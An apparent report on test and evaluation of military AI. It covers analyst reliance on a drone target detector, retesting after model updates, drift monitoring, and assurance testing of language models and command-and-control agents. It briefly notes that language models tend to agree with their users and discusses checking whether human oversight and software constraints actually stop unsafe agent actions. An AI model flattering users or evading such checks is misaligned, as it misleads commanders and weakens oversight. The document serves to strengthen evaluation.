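The earlier estimate that the unit would report 77% of vehicles in time assumed that the analyst confirms 90% of the model's correct detections. Testers can learn that confirmation rate only by testing the analyst and model together, and it may change whenever developers change the model. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) points out that an AI that is 95% reliable may do worse in practice than one that is 90% reliable, if its users struggle to correct its errors.

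*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reviews five experiments in which a simulated algorithm helped people compare photographs of faces. The help made them more accurate, but never as accurate as the algorithm alone, because they overturned some of its correct decisions and missed some of its errors.

Military organisations do not always publish a score for people and AI working together. In DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment with British and Canadian operators, software drafted plans for air battles. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the best software took under a minute per plan and 97% of its plans were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48% of theirs were viable. The paper gives no score for plans that people made with the software, although the Air Force intends people to make the final decisions. AFCEA, a military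 communications association, reported that combined teams in an earlier experiment in the series decided seven times faster on average, but it gave separate error figures for people and machines.

### Accepting false alerts and ignoring true ones

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Reliance is calibrated when people depend on a system about as much as its performance warrants.

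Testers can measure reliance by comparing an analyst's decisions with the truth:

misuse = false alerts accepted / false alerts seen

disuse = correct alerts rejected / correct alerts seen

The drone's model raises about 20 false alerts and 9.5 correct ones per patrol. An operator who accepted 10% of the false alerts (misuse) would send two false reports per patrol, the most the commander allows, and one who rejected 10% of the correct alerts (disuse) would miss about one vehicle.

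*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) used these formulas in a study of 36 active-duty US personnel whose job includes finding threats on the seabed. Each searched sonar images with and without software that circled possible targets. While they were alert, they accepted about 27% of the software's false cues and rejected about 22% of its correct ones. The software made almost no difference to how many of the main targets they found, which was 79.4% with it and 78.7% without it. The researchers could not disclose how well the software performs alone, so nobody outside the programme can tell how much of its ability the operators failed to use.

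Neither formula covers vehicles that the model misses. In 48 patrols that each pass ten vehicles, the drone's model would miss about 24. If analysts found 12 of those, their 50% success rate would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, even if all the results were independent. An ordinary field test therefore provides very little information about errors of omission.

Misuse also includes mistakes people would have made anyway. A tractor under a tarpaulin may fool an analyst whether or not the model marks it. To measure automation bias, testers need to show analysts the same scenes without the alerts and see how much the error rate changes.

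### Workload, awareness and trust

Reliance often depends on the operator's state, which testers measure in several ways:

| Quantity | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | How much of a person's capacity the task takes up | Ratings, such as the ten-point Bedford scale for pilots or the NASA Task Load Index; performance on a second task |
| Situation awareness | Knowing what is nearby, what it means and what is likely to happen next | Pausing a simulation and asking the operator factual questions |
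| Trust | The belief that one can depend on the system | Questionnaires, such as the 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues |
| Sleepiness | How hard a person finds it to stay awake | The nine-point Karolinska scale |

DOD's guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends measuring situation awareness by more than self-report, because people do not know what they have missed. It also advises testing with representative users instead of "golden" crews, and at unusual as well as normal workloads. The drone's analysts should therefore include some recent graduates of the training course, and some patrols should produce far more than 30 alerts.

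Researchers have validated some of these instruments, but only for particular purposes. Smith and colleagues cite work that checked the Karolinska scale against brain recordings and performance. They also found that the trust checklist's questions measure trust and distrust separately, as its designers had found. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reports that nobody has yet developed a workload rating scale specifically for testing aircraft with AI. According to the guidebook, several other concepts need new survey scales, and no ready-made measure exists for how an AI's explanations affect its users. An Army laboratory has been working on standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Short, Cady and colleagues describe collecting data for these standards from more than 80 soldiers in exercises and simulations.

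Even a validated trust questionnaire does not measure reliance. Smith and colleagues kept operators awake for about 24 hours, and average trust in the software fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale. But misuse and disuse showed no clear change, which testers using only the questionnaire would have missed. The operators' confidence in their own false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5 out of 5, which matters because commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate.

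### What happens when the AI is wrong

The experiment closest to the drone analyst's job comes from British researchers with funding from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, had 17 people watch a virtual-reality view from a drone flying over dim countryside. A marker appeared over each object, and its colour showed whether an AI judged the object to be a target. Participants had 2.5 seconds to decide for themselves, and knew that the AI could be wrong. Each of them worked with two versions of it:

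| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before its judgement appeared | None | About 0.9 to 1.6 seconds |
| How often the AI was right | 78% | 90% |
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Participants' overall accuracy, calculated from the rows above | 79% | 87% |

Accuracy was 37 points lower when the fast AI was wrong than when it was right, and 29 points lower with the slow AI. Overall, participants did about as well as the fast AI would have done alone, and slightly worse than the slow one. Baker and colleagues attribute the different responses to timing, but the fast AI was also less accurate, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of timing and AI accuracy. It also had no condition without AI, so it cannot show how much wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy and how much right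 advice raised it.

The researchers then simulated teams of eight by combining the participants' answers. When the AI was wrong, these teams were right 74% of the time with the fast version and 100% with the slow one. Adding analysts is less useful when the same false cue misleads all of them.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point resisted wrong advice better than members of the public did. The 236 cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice, usually from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answers. Across the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar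 age and education. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as sex and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was the more common problem. This is much less convincing, because they counted any failure to switch after correct advice as a rejection. The comparison uses 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes many in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

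The timing of the AI's opinion may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Baker's participants saw it while they were deciding, but the cadets had to commit to an answer first. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that committing first reduces over-reliance on the AI. It would also take extra time on a real patrol. Testers should therefore treat the analyst's procedure as part of the system, and repeat some trials if the army changes it.

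Operators may also defer to a system more when they hear that it has been tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when Kahn and colleagues told them that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. If the drone's analysts learn during a trial that the model has passed its laboratory tests, they may reject fewer of its alerts.

The choice of test participants also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when online workers did unfamiliar ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review in which under-reliance was the more common problem. But high stakes alone may not prevent overtrust. In two simulations described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants' accuracy fell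 by about 20% after an AI gave them random feedback on whom to kill.

### Many test points but few people

Testers want to try a learned model in thousands of conditions, but analysts cannot work through that many. They get tired, and they learn what the test contains. Helmer and colleagues also expect tens of participants at best for most systems.

Having each analyst judge more alerts helps little, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. Suppose eight analysts judge 180 alerts each, with a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same analyst. Under the formula for repeated runs, these 1,440 decisions provide as much information as about 76 independent ones, and adding alerts could never raise that above 80. Forty analysts judging 36 alerts each would make the same number of decisions but provide the equivalent of 320 independent ones.

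**Within-person and between-person designs.** In a within-person design, each analyst works both with and without the AI. In a between-person design, some analysts work with the AI and others work without it. Suppose analysts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but the benefit they get from the AI has a standard deviation of only 4. Ignoring chance variation in each score, a test with ten analysts who work both ways can estimate the average benefit to within about 3 points, while a test with two separate groups of ten can estimate it only to within about 9.

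The within-person design works only if the first session does not distort the second. An analyst who starts with the AI may learn from its alerts where tanks tend to hide, then do better without it. Testers usually have half the analysts start with the AI and half without it, but this cancels the effect only if it is equally strong in both orders. They can also limit learning by rarely repeating items. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* describes a checking task in which no reference item appeared more than twice. A between-person design avoids carry-over but relies on the groups being alike, which is risky with ten people in each.

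Sometimes there are too few operators for either design. Smith and colleagues had access to their operators for only a short training period, so nobody did an overnight session without the software. Their study therefore cannot show whether the software helped tired operators.

**Selecting cases by model behaviour.** Testers can run the model alone on thousands of recorded scenes, then show analysts a small selection that includes its correct alerts, false alerts and misses. They combine the results as

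share found = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*,

where *r* is the model's recall, *a* the share of its detections that analysts confirm, and *b* the share of its misses that analysts find. If *r* is 95%, *a* is 90% and *b* is 40%, the unit finds 87.5% of vehicles. This uses the analysts' time well, but it assumes that they treat a miss in the same way whether misses are common or rare. If they search less carefully in service and *b* is really 10%, the overall share falls only to 86%. The difference would be far greater under a new type of camouflage net that the model usually misses.

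**Seeding known errors.** Testers can also insert errors deliberately. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes experiments with a mock model that marked the wrong object, missed the target, or did both in the same image. Choosing how many errors to insert is difficult. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, used a system that was right 75% of the time, to produce enough errors to measure over-reliance without making participants distrust it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used a system that was right 80% of the time.

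Results at those error rates may overstate how well analysts would catch the errors of a more accurate system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who sees an error every few minutes stays suspicious, but one who has seen 200 correct outputs may not. If a system is rarely wrong, testers should give many analysts one or two seeded errors each. They should copy these errors from the model's own records so that they are as hard to catch as real ones. For example, a false alert on a rock is much easier to reject than one on a wreck.

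**Simulated operators.** Testers could run a computer model of the analyst through any number of patrols. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) measured how often people classified objects correctly at different workloads, and found that a simple random model matched their error rates well. But the researchers excluded everyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which left 18 of 28 participants. In a military test, an operator's failure to keep up is a valid result, and a simulation built without such people would be too optimistic. Helmer and colleagues say that there is not yet a validated way to simulate operators. For now, simulated analysts are best used to choose which workloads to try with real analysts.

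### When a human in the loop counts as a safeguard

Officials often describe an AI-enabled system as safe because a person can reject its output. Helmer and colleagues observe that many programmes assume people will correct the machine's errors, and that testers generally do not check this effectively. People can also reject output that is correct. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

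The claim often depends on multiplying error rates that are not independent. Objects that confuse a model may also be hard for people to identify, and the alert itself may sway the analyst. The drone's model wrongly marks 1% of harmless objects, and an analyst working alone might also mistake 1% of them for armoured vehicles. Multiplying these rates gives one harmless object in 10,000 that fools both, or one every five patrols. But if the analyst accepts 10% of the model's false alerts, there will be two false reports on every patrol, ten times as many.

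Suppose, in a more dangerous version of the invented example, that artillery fires two minutes after an alert unless the analyst cancels the strike. A test plan would have to check each assumption behind the safeguard:

| Assumption | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The analyst notices errors | Share of seeded errors recognised, including under heavy workload and late in a shift |
| The analyst does not reject alerts indiscriminately | Share of rejections that were justified; share of correct alerts rejected |
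| There is enough time | Share of rejections that come too late |
| The rejection takes effect | Share of cancellations that reach the guns and stop the strike |
| The analyst improves the result | Errors by the AI alone, the analyst alone and the two together on the same scenes |

If the analyst recognises 90% of false alerts, rejects 80% of those in time, and the radio delivers 95% of the cancellations, the safeguard stops 68% of mistaken strikes. Reporting only the 90% would overstate the protection. Average reaction time would also be misleading, because the slowest decisions are the ones that lead to a strike.

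Testers need to count justified rejections because an analyst who rejected every alert would catch every seeded error. On a typical patrol, about 68% of that analyst's rejections would be correct, since most alerts are false. An analyst who rejected 90% of the false alerts and 10% of the true ones would be right in 95% of rejections and would still report most of the vehicles.

A human analyst may be worth keeping even if the AI alone does better on average. The analyst might recognise a school bus that the model has never seen, or know that friendly troops have just moved into the area. The test plan should include such cases, because a test of familiar scenes would give the analyst little chance to show this advantage.

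Showing that the safeguard works can take more people than a programme has. Under the zero-failure rule, testers would need 29 independent successes to show with 95% confidence that it stops at least 90% of mistaken strikes. Several seeded errors given to the same analyst are not independent, so ideally the test would use 29 analysts with one error each. If the army can spare only eight, even a perfect result would show, with the same confidence, only that the safeguard stops at least about 69% of mistaken strikes.

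## Retesting systems that change after approval

If the army found 29 analysts for such a test and the safeguard passed, the result would apply to one version of the model, with one camera, against an enemy using that month's deceptions. All of these can change after an official approves the system, and testers then have to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Four ways that evidence goes out of date

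| Change | Invented drone example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate update | The developer retrains the model to recognise a new troop carrier |
| Changed equipment or tactics | The army fits a new camera, or crews start flying higher |
| Data drift: the inputs change | Leaves fall, and vehicles appear against bare branches |
| Concept drift: the right answer for an input changes | The enemy starts painting working tanks to look burnt out |

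The army chooses when to make the first two changes, so it can test beforehand. Drift comes without warning, and concept drift is the harder kind to notice. Before the enemy's trick, an image of a charred tank nearly always showed a wreck, which the commander did not want reported. Afterwards, an identical image may show a tank that can fire. Software that compares new images with old ones could detect the bare branches, but it would not flag the charred tank as unusual.

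A few systems may keep learning after fielding. Test results for such a system are "only a snapshot", according to the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could affect how it crosses any brown terrain. The guidebook also warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. Skills for rare but important situations are especially at risk, because everyday use does not refresh them. AI agents that keep a memory between tasks can also change without a software update.

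### What a better average can hide

Suppose the developer retrains the drone's model, and testers run both versions on the same 1,000 difficult images, each showing one armoured vehicle:

| | New model finds it | New model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model finds it | 770 | 30 |
| Old model misses it | 80 | 120 |

The share of vehicles found rises from 80% to 85%, but the new model misses 30 vehicles that the old one found. Researchers call these cases negative flips. If they are scattered across all types of scene, the army may accept them in return for the 80 vehicles that only the new model finds. But suppose that 24 of the 30 are among the 100 images of netted vehicles in woodland, and that the new model finds only four vehicles there that the old one missed. If the old model found 62 of those 100, the new one finds 42, so the update has made the drone much worse in the conditions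 that worried planners most.

Testers can detect this with a paired comparison, which uses only the cases where the two versions disagree. If the versions were equally good at finding netted vehicles in woodland, each of the 28 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of at least 24 going against the new model would then be about 1 in 11,000, so luck is a poor explanation. Before the test, planners should choose which groups of conditions to compare, because searching through a hundred groups afterwards will turn up some that look worse by chance.

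Pairing also makes the overall comparison more precise. If the images are independent, the gain of 5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 2 points. With a separate set of 1,000 images for each version, the margin would be about 3.3 points, and testers would need about 2,700 images per version to reduce it to about 2.

Some new errors are normal when a model is updated. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were right 78.3% of the time, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If each model was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would have introduced errors on 5.2% of all images without changing the score. A plan that allowed no new errors would therefore reject almost every update. The drone's plan might allow new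 errors on up to 3% of all images but none on a short list of critical cases, such as large columns.

Developers can also train an updated model to make fewer new errors. Yan and colleagues penalised a new model when its outputs differed from the old model's, and penalised it more heavily on images that the old model had classified correctly. In one experiment this cut new errors from 6.4% of images to 2.4%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. The experiment used civilian photographs, but a programme could reasonably ask its contractor to try the method.

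Some updates are riskier than others. According to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), retraining on the old and new data together, the obvious way to use new data, produces many negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that these are most likely when developers add new categories, and that they can occur even where the old model was confident. Teaching a drone to recognise a new troop carrier could therefore make it worse at recognising tanks. An update can also make a model easier to deceive, which *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats as a separate problem from lost accuracy. Testers should therefore repeat both their attacks and their ordinary tests on the new version.

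Software that could predict which answers an update had spoiled would help with retesting. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that could do this in six updates to small language models. In one case, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and the new model chose the howler monkey. No signal worked best in every case. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence ranked a spoiled answer as riskier than an unspoiled one 82% to 85% of the time when the researchers already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly, but only 59% to 63% of the time when they didn't. Guessing would give 50%.

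Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly improved overall accuracy in only one of the three examples they discuss, by 1.8 percentage points, or about three programming problems in a set of 164. For now, testers have to find new errors by running both versions on cases with known answers.

### Deciding which results still count

Change-impact analysis means tracing each earlier test result to the components and conditions it depended on, and checking which have changed. This requires a record of versions, which for the drone should cover the alert threshold, the image-processing software, the camera and the analysts' instructions, as well as the model's parameters and training data. Lowering the alert threshold, for example, may double an analyst's workload even though the model's parameters stay the same.

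| Change | Results that probably still hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | Flight endurance; radio delays | Model tests in every condition; some patrols with analysts |
| The army fits a new camera | Radio delays, if the video needs no more bandwidth | Model tests on the new images; how far away analysts can recognise a vehicle |
| Crews fly higher | Results from the old altitude, for patrols that still use it | Model tests and patrols at the new altitude |
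| Each analyst takes on a second drone | Model results | Trials with analysts under the heavier workload |

With ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and retest only those. Retraining can alter every parameter in a model, so engineers cannot show by inspection that an update meant to improve detection in snow has left detection in woodland unchanged. Tracing changes can therefore save a great deal of testing on the parts around the model but very little on the model itself.

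A deliberate change may also make the tests out of date. DOD's guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that programmes may have to revise their datasets and performance measures, revalidate the data and model, and renew certification under the directive on autonomous weapons. If the drone's model is retrained to recognise a new troop carrier, for example, testers cannot tell from the old test images whether it can.

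Testers need both a fixed regression set, which they run on every version, and fresh cases. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) suggests that a team can build its regression set from critical use cases. The fixed set lets testers compare versions, but developers may gradually tune the model to it. Fresh cases can reveal this if testers also run the old version on them. Suppose the new model finds 85% of vehicles in the fixed set but only 78% in recent footage. If the old model finds 70% there, the update is an improvement and the enemy has become harder to find. If the old model finds 82%, the developer has probably tuned the new one to the fixed set.

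Much of this work can be automated. The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems tells test organisations to automate regression testing as far as possible. CDAO's 2024 briefing recommends connecting test tools to the software that developers use to train and store models, so that each new version goes through the test plan automatically. A computer could run the drone's regression set overnight, but patrols with analysts would still take weeks.

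### Looking for drift without knowing the truth

The Department of Defense's manual requires test organisations to enable "timely detection of data drift" but does not explain how. In combat, testers rarely learn what the targets actually were. A commander who fires at what a drone reported as a tank may see something burn without learning whether it was a decoy, and a vehicle the drone failed to detect leaves no record.

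Checking the drone's alerts doesn't solve this. Suppose the enemy has 500 vehicles in the area and the model's detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, so it finds 300 of them instead of 400. If soldiers inspect a sample of the alerts, they may find the same proportion correct as before, because the sample doesn't include the vehicles the model missed. The number of detections has fallen by a quarter, but the same would have happened if the enemy had withdrawn 125 vehicles.

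Testers can watch substitute signals, each of which has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

| Signal | What it may reveal | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New images look unlike the training images | A new season, new terrain or a dirty lens | The model may cope well with the difference |
| The model's confidence falls | Unfamiliar scenes | The model may be confidently wrong about a new deception |
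| Analysts reject more alerts | More false alerts | Analysts may be tired or have lost trust in the model |
| The model disagrees more with radar or an older version | One of them has become worse | Both may miss the same vehicles |

None of these measures the detection rate. To estimate it, the army has to check deliberately for vehicles the model missed. A second analyst could search a random sample of video in which the model raised no alert. Without telling the analyst, the army could also fly the drone past vehicles in known positions, including captured ones under the enemy's latest nets.

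Even a small check of this kind can catch a large drop in performance quickly. Suppose the drone passes 20 known vehicles a week, the unit normally reports 80% of them, and testers investigate whenever it reports 12 or fewer. If nothing has changed and the results are independent, they will investigate needlessly about once every 31 weeks. If the true rate drops to 60%, they have a 58% chance of noticing in the first week and an 83% chance within two. A slow decline to 75% would take much longer to detect, so testers should also add up the results over several months.

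The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends monitoring fielded systems by collecting logs and user feedback and having red teams attack them, but notes that this takes people and equipment, can disrupt operations and creates security risks. A stream of data about which vehicles the drone had missed, for example, would be extremely valuable to the enemy.

### Triggers, rollback and restriction

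A monitoring plan needs to state what will trigger an investigation or a new test, who will act on it, and what the unit should do in the meantime. For the drone, the triggers might include any change to the model or camera, a week of poor results on the known vehicles, and an intelligence report of a new type of net. Intelligence is especially useful because it can lead to a test before failures begin.

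The Department of Defense's manual tells testers to support automatic alerts and ways of returning to a safer mode or an earlier version (rollback). Rollback is a good remedy when an update caused the problem. It does little when conditions in the field have changed, because the older model was probably not trained on the new nets either. In that case the army could restrict the drone to open ground, or have analysts search all the woodland video themselves until a better model is ready.

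Rolling back to an old model needs its own test. The old model may not work with a new camera or a revised ground station, and analysts who have learned to rely on the new version may trust the old one too much. Testers should time the whole procedure with an ordinary crew, from the order to switch until the old version produces usable alerts.

### The argument over retesting every update

In a January memorandum, the Department of War (2026) set a goal of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must remove, and stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. By law, the director of operational testing must still approve test plans for major programmes,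 but the board appears able to waive the retesting rules in the department's manual. The manual also excludes generative AI, so its retesting rules do not cover the models that the department wants to replace most quickly.

The case for releasing updates quickly is stronger than testers sometimes admit, because the old version stays in use during the retest. Suppose a full retest of the drone takes six weeks. New enemy nets have cut the old model's detection rate to 50%, and an update detects 75% in the developer's tests but would detect only 30% if it had a hidden fault. Releasing the update immediately gives a higher expected detection rate during those six weeks unless the chance of a hidden fault is above about 56%. But if the old model still detects 78% and the update detects 80% in the developer's tests, waiting is better once the chance of the same fault is above 4%. The argument for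 releasing an update before the retest is finished is therefore much stronger when the old model is failing than when it still works well.

This calculation assumes that nobody would notice the fault during the six weeks and that all missed vehicles are equally harmful. It also leaves out the overnight regression test, which is very hard to justify skipping because it takes almost no time and would catch many faults.

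Full retesting after every update is often impractical. Repeating the drone's 48 patrols after each monthly update would take 1,152 flight hours a year. According to DOD's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, programmes will have to keep paying for test teams and equipment that they might have cut after fielding a conventional system. Otherwise, testers may have to delay useful updates or approve them without enough evidence.

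Testing each update only against the one before it can miss a gradual decline in performance. Suppose the plan accepts any version whose detection rate is no more than one percentage point below its predecessor's. Ten updates could each pass and together lower the rate by ten points. Testers should therefore also compare every new version with the one the official originally approved.

### Agreeing limits in advance

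As a compromise, officials could approve a set of changes, and the tests for them, in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this for medical devices that contain AI. Under its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and validate them, and what effects they may have. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then introduce the listed changes without a new application for each.

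The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025), and some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

A similar plan for the drone could let the developer retrain the model on new images of the same vehicles from the same camera. Each new version would have to stay within the limit on new errors, find every critical case, and score no more than two points below the approved version on either type of ground. Adding a category of vehicle, changing the camera or sending alerts straight to the commander would need a new decision.

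This would make routine updates much faster without letting the developer decide what counts as routine. It would work less well for the army than for a hospital, because doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later and diseases do not deliberately evade detection. An enemy may force the army to make a change the plan does not cover, just when the army has the least time to seek approval. The plan should therefore include an emergency route, with a minimum set of tests and an expiry date for the temporary approval.

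### Fielding an update in phases

Phased fielding limits the harm from a bad update by giving it to a few units first. Before that, the army can run the new model alongside the old one on the same live video, without showing the new model's alerts to the analyst. Reviewers can then learn which version is better under real conditions by examining only the objects on which the two disagree, although they will not find vehicles that both miss. They also will not learn how analysts respond to the new alerts, so the army should next give the update to one or two crews.

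Planners should set the length of each phase of a rollout by the number of patrols rather than the number of days. If an update has a serious fault that appears on average once in 100 patrols, there is a 74% chance that it won't appear in a first phase of 30 patrols. By the zero-failure rule, planners need 299 patrols for a 95% chance of seeing it. The first units to receive the update should include some that work in the conditions where a failure would matter most, and they should keep the old version ready to use.

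## Testing language models and AI agents

The Department of Defense's retesting rules suit systems that learned from labelled examples, such as the detector on the hypothetical drone, but they do not apply to the language models and AI agents the department is now fielding. A language model generates text in response to text. An AI agent uses such a model to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools, memory and sometimes the help of other agents.

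### Fielding ahead of the rules

The Department of Defense plans to extend its manual on AI-enabled systems to generative AI once test procedures mature, but commanders are already using it. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. In June 2026 the department announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work in August after months of security testing. Security testing does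 not establish whether staff officers can rely on the product's answers.

These systems still need operational tests, because DoD Instruction 5000.98 covers all operational testing. But the manual's specific requirements for AI, such as an independent test dataset, do not apply to them. No public military rule appears to fill this gap. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not name an office to do the work or direct any money to it. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, the US civilian standards institute, has published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, so such a guide can help planners test a model, but not a whole agent working with a headquarters staff.

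Testers improve procedures partly by using them on real programmes, so waiting for procedures to mature also slows their improvement. An interim rule requiring programmes to record their methods and share the results would produce better procedures sooner.

### From answers to trajectories

Testers can treat a language model that only answers questions much like other models with variable outputs. Suppose the invented drone's brigade uses one to summarise patrol reports. Testers split each summary into separate statements, check each statement against the reports, and count false statements and important omissions. If 50 summaries contain 400 statements and 12 are false, 3% of the statements are false. But if those 12 fall in 11 different summaries, 22% of the summaries contain a false statement. The second figure matters because the commander reads whole summaries. Testers should also reword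 their questions, because language models tend to agree with their users. For example, they can check that the answer to "Is the bridge intact?" stays the same when an officer adds that the commander thinks it is.

An agent is harder to test because it takes actions. Suppose the brigade also has an agent called the patrol planner, and an officer asks it to find out whether a bridge is usable. The planner reads intelligence reports, checks the weather, asks the air controllers whether the airspace is clear, and sends the drone a flight plan. The agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of steps, tool uses and changes in the surrounding systems. If the planner skipped the airspace check and sent the drone through the path of friendly artillery shells, it might still return a clear photograph of the bridge, and testers who scored only the photograph would record a success.

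### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

The fullest public account of this problem comes from Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They went through 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. They then worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system under test, and compared this with seven properties of agents, such as memory that persists between tasks. About a dozen interviews with testers, acquisition specialists and others informed the findings. The result is a list of eight assumptions:

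| Established methods assume that | An agent weakens this because |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | It puts together new sequences of actions during the task |
| Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses which databases and sensors to consult |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | Units may connect more of them after approval |
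| Repeated trials are independent results of one stable process | A small early difference can change every later step |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory can change its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The goal stays fixed | It may reorder its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents act on text that other agents wrote during the task |
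| An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | It may take many fast steps, some through other agents |

One of the paper's cases shows why sampling classes of behaviour can fail. An agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other, an hour before the main attack, removes the unit screening it. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester who groups actions by type might try the first and assume it represents the second. Grouping actions by consequence is better. For example, planners could create a class for all moves that leave another unit unprotected shortly before an attack. They would still have to think of that class, and an agent can combine units and orders in ways nobody has listed.

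An agent might change priorities across several headquarters because it responded correctly to new intelligence or because it misread what the commander wanted, and the new list of priorities would look the same either way. Testers can learn more by controlling the information the agent receives. For example, they could run the same scenario 20 times with a new report of enemy armour and 20 times without it. If the agent moves the northern sector to the top of the list in 18 runs with the report and 2 without, the report probably caused the change, while figures of 18 and 15 would suggest another cause. A commander should decide before the test whether such a report would justify the change, since the runs can only show what caused it.

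Richard and colleagues ran no tests. They inferred from descriptions of methods and agents that the assumptions weaken, so they cannot show how much any real system departs from them. They chose interviewees through personal contacts and could not see classified work or the unwritten habits of test ranges. How much the assumptions weaken also depends on the agent's design. A patrol planner with no memory between tasks and a fixed list of six tools would satisfy several of them fairly well. Programmes can therefore make an agent easier to test by limiting its flexibility, and they should decide whether to do so before they write the test plan.

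Armies already rely on staff officers whose behaviour nobody can specify, and exercises are a sensible model for testing agents. But an officer has years of training and a record that others can check. One officer's blind spot also usually does not affect every headquarters, whereas copies of the same agent can all make the same mistake on the same day.

### Claims narrow enough to test

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim such as "the agent is safe for command and control". They propose ten narrower claims that an assurance case, meaning a structured argument from evidence to fitness for use, might support. The tests in the last column are invented:

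| Subject | Claim | Possible test of the patrol planner |
|---|---|---|
| Mission limits | The agent can be trusted in a stated role and context | Daylight reconnaissance tasks, plus some tasks outside that role |
| Trajectories | Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the result looks good | Hide known unsafe runs among good ones |
| Constraints | Software checks dangerous actions before they take effect | Attempt a forbidden flight by every available route |
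| Detecting change | Testers can separate a change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Compare repeated runs from this month and the first month |
| Explaining change | Testers can find the cause and judge whether the change was justified | Repeat a run with one item of memory removed |
| Correction | Corrections reach everything that affects decisions in time | Correct a false report, then look for plans that still use it |
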